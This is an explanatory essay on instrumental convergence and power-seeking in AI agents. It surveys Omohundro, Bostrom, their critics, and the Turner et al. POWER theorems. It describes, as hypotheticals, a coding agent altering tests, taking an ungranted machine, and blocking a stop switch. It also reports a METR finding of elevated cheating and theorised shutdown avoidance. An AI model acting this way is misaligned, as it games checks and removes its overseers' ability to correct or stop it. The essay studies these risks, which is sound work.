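# Power-seeking and self-directed goals in advanced AI: why a capable system might choose its own strategy within human limits

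## What does it mean for an AI system to set its own goals?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions, over many steps, according to how well they serve a goal. Someone who gives an agent a job usually states the goal and leaves the method open, so the agent has to work out what to do first, what it needs and what to do when something fails. Since the late 2000s, some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this arrangement is dangerous. They point out that staying in operation, holding resources and keeping options open would help with almost any goal, so a very capable agent might seek all of these without being asked to. This claim is called instrumental convergence. In the worst case, such an agent would gain power over people, where power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Other philosophers think the argument establishes much less than it appears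 to.

The phrase "set their own goals" comes up throughout this dispute, but it is imprecise. In a sense, a coding agent that decides to tidy up a messy file before extending it has set itself a goal, and so has a film machine that turns on its makers. Distinguishing such cases requires a few definitions.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it answers and stops. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes how such a model can become part of a "language agent". A user states an objective in ordinary language, the model writes a plan, other software carries it out, and the model uses the results to revise the plan.

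Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. It sends the model the objective, a list of tools, such as a command line or file editor, and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with text that names a tool and says how to use it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or the amount of text. The record serves as the agent's memory, but a model can only take in so much text at once, so many scaffolds also let it keep notes in files and reread them later.

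The loop does not require the model to be conscious or to want things as a person does. Saying that an agent pursues a goal means that its behaviour changes with the circumstances in ways that keep leading towards the same result. Tarsney notes that people disagree about whether every sufficiently capable AI system must behave like this. He thinks people will probably build such systems anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labour.

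### Goals, expected utility and reward

In a hypothetical case, a software company tells an agent on Monday morning to raise a program's test score as far as possible by Friday. The score is the number of automatic checks, out of a hundred, that the program passes. The agent has one machine and no internet access, and the staff can stop it at any moment with a switch.

Preset limits are restrictions that people set before an agent starts work. They include the single machine, the missing internet connection and the stop switch, as well as instructions, permissions and budgets. Some preset limits, called containment, restrict what a system can reach or affect, whatever it is trying to do. Cutting the machine off from the internet is containment, but an instruction to leave the tests alone would not be, because it works only if the agent follows it.

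A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The goal that someone assigns an agent need not be its final goal. If staff ask an agent to raise a test score, it might pursue the score for its own sake, or only because its final goal is to do what the staff want. It would act in much the same way in either case until it found a way to raise the score that the staff would hate, which it would have reason to use only if the score were its final goal.

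Theorists usually model the choice of means with expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a value, its utility, weights that value by the outcome's probability under a given strategy, and adds up the results:

expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

It then follows the strategy with the highest sum. A strategy here is a complete plan that specifies an action for every point at which the agent might have to choose.

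Suppose that utility is the test score and that the program passes 60 tests at the start of Monday. The agent could fix four tests a day all week and finish with a score of 80. Or it could spend Monday building a tool that runs the tests faster, which has a 0.75 probability of working. If the tool works, the agent fixes seven tests a day for the remaining four days and finishes with 88. If the tool fails, the agent continues at four a day and finishes with 76. The expected score is 0.75 × 88 + 0.25 × 76 = 85, which is higher than 80, so the agent builds the tool. Nobody mentioned a tool, and the agent has no use for one beyond Friday, but it derived the subgoal from the assigned goal and some facts about the week.

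Expected utility is an idealisation. A language model has no table of utilities that an engineer could read. Tarsney adopts the framework because it constrains only how an agent matches means to ends and allows any ranking of outcomes, but he calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". He also doubts a well-known argument that training would make any sufficiently optimised agent fit this framework.

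Reward is different from utility, though the two are easy to confuse. Reward is the score that training uses to strengthen some behaviour and weaken other behaviour. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, received plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, and over many games the training made winning moves more likely. When training ends, the system keeps the habits of choice that the reward shaped. Those habits might amount to pursuing what the designers meant the reward to stand for, or something else that happened to earn reward during training, and a high training score alone is not enough to tell which.

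### Three things the phrase can mean

When the agent builds the test-running tool, it is "setting its own goals" in the mildest sense, because it derives subgoals from the goal it was assigned. This is ordinary, and it is what the customer is paying for. People who delegate a task leave the method open, and a manager who had to spell out every step for an employee would save little work by delegating. An agent that formed no subgoals could not get past an unexpected error.

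A system can also acquire lasting goals through training, before anyone has assigned it a job. A model trained on many thousands of scored programming tasks might learn to write good programs, or it might learn to get high marks by whatever means the scoring allows. If it learned the latter, it would bring that goal to every later job. Lasting goals are not bad in themselves, and developers deliberately try to give their models some, such as being honest with users. They are a problem when the designers did not intend them, and a system that has or acts on such unintended goals is misaligned.

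In replacement, the agent drops the assigned goal and works for a different one. By Wednesday it has stopped trying to raise the score and is using the machine for some project of its own. This might happen because a lasting goal from training outweighed the instruction, or because the instruction got lost in a very long record of work. Replacement is familiar from fiction, but the case for expecting power-seeking does not depend on it, because that case assumes an agent that keeps its goal. An agent that maximised expected test score would have no reason to abandon that goal, since doing so would lower the expected score.

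The different meanings of "setting its own goals" are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose staff find an agent that was assigned to run tests busy collecting computing time. It may need the time for the tests, it may have learned in training to collect computing time wherever it can, or it may have abandoned the tests altogether. Observing its behaviour once will not show which explanation is right, and the remedies differ. A clearer instruction might fix a badly chosen subgoal but do nothing about a habit learned in training.

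### Working within limits and working around them

Here are some subgoals that the agent in the example could form, running roughly from harmless to forbidden:

- read the program and find out which tests fail, and why;
- repair the faults, starting with those that cost the most points;
- build the tool that runs the tests faster;
- save copies of its work in case the machine breaks down;
- ask the staff for a second machine, or for a few more days;
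- take up the machine's whole capacity, slowing other people's jobs;
- change the tests so that the score rises while the program stays as faulty as before;
- use a second machine that nobody has granted it;
- reach the internet despite the isolation;
- keep the staff from using the stop switch before Friday.

Each of these could raise the score. Even interfering with the switch could, because an agent stopped on Wednesday can't repair anything on Thursday. So an agent that crosses a limit may still be completely faithful to its assignment.

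The entries differ in how the strategy treats the limits. An agent with only one machine has to decide which tests to run overnight and which can wait, and this kind of strategy accepts the limit as part of the problem. Asking for a second machine also stays within the limits, because the people who set them still make the decision. Taking a machine without permission treats the restriction as an obstacle, like a slow test or a full disk. If the agent's utility depends only on the score, then restrictions and ordinary obstacles really are equivalent, because both are facts about the surroundings that lower the score, and all that matters is how much effort it would take to change them.

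Changing the tests breaks none of the three limits that the company set, yet everyone involved would call it cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had to define cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) counted a model as cheating if it improved its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. Those expected constraints include limits that nobody wrote down. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold, but added that the rate can also depend on how the scaffold's prompts are worded.

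### How long a task agents can complete

An AI agent has much more room to choose its own strategy in a week-long job than in a ten-minute one, and the length of jobs that agents can manage has been growing fast.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, from 2025, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

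By mid-2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A new edition with longer tasks followed in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that on the new edition, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That would put the Monday-to-Friday job above within reach.

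METR attaches several warnings to the measure. A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it well. The tasks behind the earlier horizons were also self-contained and could be checked by a computer, unlike most paid work. The November edition included some work that calls for judgment, and the models did poorly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time hardly changed,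 but a plausible systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon estimated at a 40-hour week could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

Figures from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a company report of November 2026, estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that serves models to users. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models improved. In *The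 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses a standard of 80 percent success instead of 50 percent. By that standard, he puts the task length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments of his own, and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's numbers are a good reason to doubt forecasts that apply METR's curve directly to real jobs. They are less reassuring about whether agents will stay within limits, because an agent that fails at a task still chooses subgoals throughout the run, and it can cross a limit as easily in a failed run as in a successful one. People are also unlikely to be watching each step. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more.

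## Why would a system given one goal adopt others?

A coding agent that builds a tool to run tests adopts a subgoal that its assignment never mentioned, and nobody would object. Some theorists make a more general and worrying claim that agents with quite different assignments and surroundings would arrive at a few of the same subgoals, including staying in operation and gathering resources. People worked out parts of this argument long before anyone had built an agent that warranted concern.

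### Early warnings

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it. He cited checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them. Such machines were fast, so their owners might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. If people cannot step in once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

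The bottle factory does nothing to stop its owner from closing it. Wiener came closer to describing a conflict when he compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. But he did not explain why a clever machine with a harmless task would work against the people who gave it that task.

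Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, suggested the example of a program told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Its computers are too slow, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build more of them. The goal is harmless and is what the programmers intended, so all the harm comes from the means. Another problem, if it were hard enough, would lead to much the same plan.

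### A chess robot that resists its owner

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument. He claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions, because it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He called the tendencies behind this behaviour "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

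The drive towards self-protection is the easiest to understand. If someone switches off a chess-playing robot, it can play no more chess, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this and explained it to his friends, while adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

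*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, derives the other drives in a similar way. A chess robot that improves its own algorithms plays better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. A change that damaged its goals would spoil every later game, so it also has a strong reason to protect them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), someone tries to make the robot play checkers as well, and it resists because it would then play less chess. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so the robot will try to acquire those too.

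Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would have consistent goals, because inconsistent goals waste resources and leave a system open to exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. Competitors can exploit such an agent, so markets and evolution tend to remove the inconsistencies that are currently being exploited. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would go further and remove every inconsistency it could find, as long as the repair didn't take too many resources. In the limit, it would maximise expected utility.

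Omohundro said that if changing itself would serve a system's goals, the system would treat any barrier to doing so as one more problem to solve. Giving it an aversion to altering its own code would not help much either, because it could look for another arrangement with the same benefits. He was assuming a very capable system, and he did not say how capable it would have to be, or how often getting round a barrier would be worth the effort.

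### Any goal, but some of the same means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) kept most of this reasoning but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. He pointed out that most people file tax returns, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do so. They file because not filing would cause trouble for many of their other plans.

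Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be very good at all three, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system that plans brilliantly might lack the abilities needed to understand them.

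This claim is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open which ones people are likely to build. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow mentions the natural worry that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible desires. He sets the worry aside to examine the rest of the argument.

Bostrom offers the instrumental convergence thesis as a way to predict some of an advanced system's behaviour, even if the system could want anything. He argues that several things are worth having for many final goals and in many situations because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Because the thesis is about many agents rather than all of them, a single agent that wants to destroy itself does not refute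 it.

### Five things most agents could use

Bostrom starts with self-preservation. An agent can usually do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists to work on it. But an artificial agent need not value survival for its own sake, and software has less reason than a person to protect any particular body. If an identical copy can finish the job, stopping one copy does not set the goal back. The reason to survive can also expire, as it does for the coding agent with a Friday deadline once the final score is in.

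Bostrom considers keeping the same final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, even more basic than survival. If an agent is destroyed, a copy with the same goals will continue its work, but the agent itself would abandon that work if its final goals changed. An agent therefore has a reason to prevent future changes to its final goals, though it will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more.

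He allows several exceptions. An agent that nobody trusts might give itself the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify the change, to avoid missing profitable deals. Other parties may have preferences about its goals and make it worthwhile to adopt different ones. It might already have a final goal of becoming more compassionate. It may also delete a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never matter. Omohundro had noted similar cases, including an agent that acquires a desire for revenge and displays it to deter attackers. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* gives the example of a system that has become very poor and might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.

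Cognitive enhancement is useful because an agent that reasons better and knows more tends to make better decisions. But knowledge that will never affect a decision doesn't help an agent reach its goals, and gathering it takes time and storage. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and some goals even involve remaining ignorant of something. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. He is also more cautious than Omohundro about perfect consistency, since an agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by holding inconsistent beliefs. However, he expects enhancement to be very valuable to an agent that has nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it prefers.

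Better technology allows an agent to get more of what it values from the same inputs. Bostrom weighs this benefit against the resources needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with everything else. Technology that helps one party can also ruin another, as handloom weavers understood when they opposed mechanised looms. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have reason to perfect a great many technologies, but it might avoid some, such as those that would help rebels if its control broke down.

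The last category is resources. People often accumulate wealth for status, but Bostrom thinks a machine with nobody to impress would still have reason to gather more than a modest amount, because it could put spare resources into backups, defences or more computation. Spacecraft that built copies of themselves would make distant resources so easy to collect that even a slight benefit would justify the effort. But expansion may be a poor investment for an agent without such technology, and an agent that arrives after its competitors may find nothing left to take.

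Even an agent with a small goal can have a use for endless resources. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, that the agent is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, and that another check, with any repairs, would make it 99.99% sure. That check adds 0.0009 to its expected utility. The next might add 0.00009, and the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. If checking doesn't lower its utility and it has nothing better to do, it never stops. But if each check also lowers its utility by 0.001, perhaps because it cares a little about wasting electricity, even the first check would lose more than it gains, so the agent doesn't check at all.

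Bostrom concludes that nobody can safely assume that an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would leave people alone. It might cooperate with them as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, even though its goal had stayed the same.

### From useful to pursued

The instrumental convergence thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do, and critics have concentrated on that move. Gallow uses himself as an example. Being a billionaire might well help him to achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than he values the money, and he might fail anyway. In terms of expected utility, trying to get something makes sense only if

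(chance of success × gain from success) − expected costs of trying

comes out higher than it does for the agent's best alternative. Showing that something would be useful establishes only that the gain is positive. Gallow thinks that the common phrase "will be incentivised" hides this gap, because it can mean either that an agent would benefit from having something or that it would be rational for the agent to go after it.

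In one thought experiment, a superintelligent agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It could improve its own mind or develop advanced technology first, but that would delay the milk.

Some defenders of the thesis reply that a superintelligence would face far smaller drawbacks than people do in acquiring resources and technology, so it would be more willing to acquire them. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so claiming that the drawbacks will be small already assumes something about the agent's desires. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of that assumption.

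Whatever an agent wants, greater capability raises its chance of success and cuts the time it needs. But how much an hour's delay or a broken rule counts against a plan still depends on the agent's desires. An agent that cared only about milk, for example, would not count theft or injury against a plan at all.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis further:

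- **Goal Realization:** some things would make a wide range of final goals more likely to succeed, in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue some of the same things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is therefore true of him and money, even though he would not pursue money by robbery. Very few people try to take over the world, partly, he thinks, because most find the prospect unappealing. Anyone who argues, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith does, that power-seeking AI could disempower humanity needs Catastrophic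 Goal Pursuit to be true. Thorstad complains that several later writers define instrumental convergence as little more than Goal Realization.

An AI might lack the scruples that stop people from robbing banks, because its designers could fail to give it the goals they intended. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but points out that a system that slightly overvalued people's drinking green tea would also be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, an agent would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so much that it outweighed all the reasons against doing so.

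Thorstad doubts that capable systems will be so crude. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do many steps into a difficult task. His stronger point is that people who predict extreme misalignment have to argue for it.

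### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin finds a problem even with the idea that resources are useful for almost any goal. Like most philosophers, he accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it "promotes" one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's wording suggests that promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, but this definition is incomplete without a baseline for comparison.

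A means to a goal cannot be defined as an action that makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would, because sometimes doing nothing is the best way to get what one wants. Comparing the action with what the agent would otherwise have done also fails. Suppose a job applicant is certain to get the job if he writes to either the department chair or the dean, and would write to the dean if he did not write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job, but it doesn't raise his probability of getting it, because writing to the dean would have guaranteed it too.

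Nor can the standard be how likely success was beforehand. Sharadin describes an academic whose chance of tenure is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He is conscientious, with an 88% chance of choosing regular publication, 10% of choosing sporadic publication and 2% of choosing none. His overall chance of tenure is therefore

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

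Since 75% is below 91.1%, publishing sporadically would count as working against tenure, which is absurd.

Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Publishing sporadically, for example, promotes tenure better than not publishing at all, but worse than publishing regularly. The same test applies to resources. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents will rarely have only those two options. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than a moderate amount would be dangerous, but it would not help with many goals. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which promoting a goal means bringing the world closer to matching it, and argues that this account also fails to show that dangerous resource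 acquisition would promote almost any goal.

One reply, suggested by the 32 paperclips, is that the two chances of success may not be exactly equal, because a million dollars could pay for someone to stand by with gum in case the store had run out. If so, even the gum buyer has some reason to prefer the million. Sharadin leaves the strength of such reasons out of his main argument, but he thinks they will usually be extremely weak. A weak reason is enough to decide what an agent does if nothing weighs against it, as with the paperclip checks that had no downside, but it hardly matters to an agent that cares about other things. Examples can't settle which kind of agent is typical. According to Thorstad, a growing number of theorists began trying to prove theorems about power-seeking because informal arguments had failed to persuade people.

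## Has it been proved that most goals favour keeping options open?

It has been proved for a simplified kind of world. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that when an agent can end up in more places by staying on than by shutting down, staying on is the best policy for most of the goals it could have. The final version of the paper came out in 2021, and most later theorems build on it. Thorstad questions what "most" means here and whether we can predict how a real system would behave by counting goals, though he does not dispute the mathematics.

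### A model of an agent and its goals

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning, where agents are trained by reward. A Markov decision process has a list of states the world can be in, a list of actions the agent can take, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. Both lists are finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in.

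A reward function gives every state a number. In these theorems, reward stands for what the agent wants rather than a training score, just as utility did for the agent with the Friday deadline. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. With γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth, and with γ = 0.99 it counts for 97%. If an agent with γ = 0.99 receives 1 at every step forever, starting now, its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

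A policy specifies an action for every state. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total of discounted reward, and V*(s) is the total it earns starting from state s. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state by averaging over many goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward of the current state, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The fraction in front keeps the totals from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state gives an agent a lot of power if, starting there, the agent could usually get plenty of whatever it turned out to want.

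The definition assumes perfect play, which sometimes gives odd results. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, so by this measure anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win. For such cases, Turner and colleagues offer a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

### Four places to end up

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. One way leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leads to a landing with three doors, each opening into a room it can never leave. Each state gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and γ is close to 1.

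Such a patient agent will spend almost all of its future in whichever permanent state it chooses, so the reward for passing through the landing hardly matters. It heads for the permanent state with the highest reward. Each of the four permanent states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4.

POWER can be calculated the same way. In shutdown the agent receives R at every step, so V* = R/(1 − γ) and V* − R = γR/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R, so POWER in shutdown is the average of R, which is 1/2. On the landing, the same steps leave the highest of three rewards. The highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so POWER there is 3/4.

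This agent treats shutdown as one of four destinations, with a reward like any other. It usually goes elsewhere only because there are three alternatives, not because it has a survival instinct. The result also depends on the agent's patience. With γ = 0, it would look just one step ahead and compare shutdown with the landing, and shutdown would be best half the time.

### What "most" means

The uniform draw makes the arithmetic easy, but nobody thinks real goals arise that way, so Turner and colleagues define "most" without it. They take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states. If the four permanent states have rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other rewards stay fixed, there are 24 ways to arrange those four rewards. Six put the 0.9 on shutdown and 18 put it behind a door. They say that most reward functions favour option A over option B if, for every reward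 function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour A as favour B.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each shuffled version has one ballot, so a goal that someone would build on purpose counts the same as one that nobody would ever think of. They acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

Their two main theorems compare the futures open to an agent, where a future records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into part of the first. Under the theorem about power, if the futures open from one state contain a copy of those open from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. Under the theorem about choice, if one action opens up a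 copy of everything another opens up, and the agent can reach those regions only through these actions, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Both theorems hold for any discount rate.

The proofs pair each reward function that favours the smaller set of futures with one that favours the larger set, produced by swapping the labels on the futures. No two reward functions produce the same result when swapped, so those that favour the smaller set cannot be in the majority.

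Exact copies are hard to find. Even the junction does not qualify, because the agent can settle in shutdown as soon as it arrives but must first spend a step on the landing to settle in a room. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which is what matters as γ approaches 1. This version counts only the places where an agent can end up, so the junction qualifies. Such agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular permanent state if they can reach others. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a permanent state, so most goals favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts kill the player, most reward functions favour escaping the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

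An action that leads to more power can be less likely to be optimal, even though POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals. Turner and colleagues construct a small world in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, and the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. Because gaining power can be a detour from the agent's goals, the claim that it usually isn't one doesn't follow from the definition of POWER. They had to prove it, and they could do so only for worlds with the right symmetries.

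### Resources and imperfect agents

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a 2015 paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, proves an earlier set of theorems about resources. It models a universe divided into regions and an agent that values each region separately and adds up the results. In some regions the agent can invest resources and get back at least as much as it put in, which the paper calls a "cheap lunch". If the agent does not care what happens in such a region, it loses nothing by taking the cheap lunch, and if it can use the proceeds to do better elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. The same holds when the agent does care about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

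Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it plausible but not very novel that agents who don't care about people would strip them of resources. As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. The claim that needs proof is that agents who do care about people would also take their resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares try to show this with a toy universe made of bits. Burning a good bit in one region gives the agent the energy to restore a spent bit in another, and the agent wants as many good bits as possible, weighted by region. Suppose people live in a region with a weight of 1 and another region has a weight of 3. The agent then loses 1 and gains 3 for each bit it burns in the human region to restore one in the other, so it strips the human region. With the weights reversed, it strips the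 other region instead. Thorstad points out that designers choose the weights and would presumably choose a high one for people. But a high weight only makes the agent want many good bits in the human region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated for that to satisfy. They may well be right, but their theorems do not establish this claim about human preferences.

Turner and colleagues assume an agent that always finds the optimal policy, which no trained system does in a complicated world. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace this with the weaker assumption that the agent's way of making decisions is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. They again use Pac-Man as an example, where the possible outcomes are the ghost, a cherry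 or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Four of the six give the 10 to a piece of fruit, so an agent that chooses the outcome with the highest utility survives in those four.

A count like this works even if the agent does not maximise anything. Suppose a device has a dial from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into the ghost at 1 and to the fruit at every other setting. The device has no goals, but Pac-Man still survives at five of the six settings. But a device that sends Pac-Man into the ghost at every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

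Turner and Tadepalli also strengthen the conclusion. Suppose each setting that leads to one outcome can be matched with n settings that lead to another, with no setting matched twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the second outcome as to the first. At the junction, this gives the full ratio of 18 to 6, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only that the settings leading to shutdown would not outnumber the others.

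Turner and Tadepalli also give a reason to expect the problem to grow as training improves. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with many rooms, an older learning algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it go anywhere else. Go-Explore, a better explorer, can reach much more of the game, and changing what the treasures are worth can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli thought in 2022 that trained agents were not dangerous in this way because they could not learn the complicated actions needed to stop their designers from switching them off, and that this safety would disappear as agents became more capable. However, this part of their argument is partly speculative, and they say that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. The results may not apply, for example, if a system's immediate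 actions can be retargeted but the outcomes it brings about cannot.

### From avoiding shutdown to seeking control

Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. The fear of permanent disempowerment depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but the theorems show only that many goals favour avoiding shutdown. This result would matter if an agent were already trying to disempower people, because they might not be able to rely on turning it off. But it does not show that the agent would try to disempower them in the first place.

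Seeking POWER also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. An agent that wanted to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales would also try to put itself in a good position to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

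So the objection holds against anyone who treats the theorems as a proof of catastrophe. But avoiding shutdown is worrying by itself. The company with the coding agent relies on its stop switch when the other limits fail, so it would want to know if most goals gave an agent a reason to keep staff away from the switch, even if the agent only wanted a few more days with the program from people.

### Counting sheep

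Thorstad's next objection uses the count to argue against the conclusion it was meant to support. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in a single step but can never leave the network.

Suppose Dreamland has five states and the agent can stay in any of them indefinitely. The junction now leads to eight places where a patient agent could settle, and five of them are in Dreamland. With independent uniform rewards, the best place is in Dreamland with probability 5/8. POWER on arrival there is 5/6, compared with 3/4 on the landing. Most goals now favour going into Dreamland and staying there, even though this has the same effect on everyone outside as switching the agent off.

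| Closed option | Chance that it is best | POWER there | POWER on the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown, one state | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Dreamland, five states | 5/8 | 5/6 | 3/4 |

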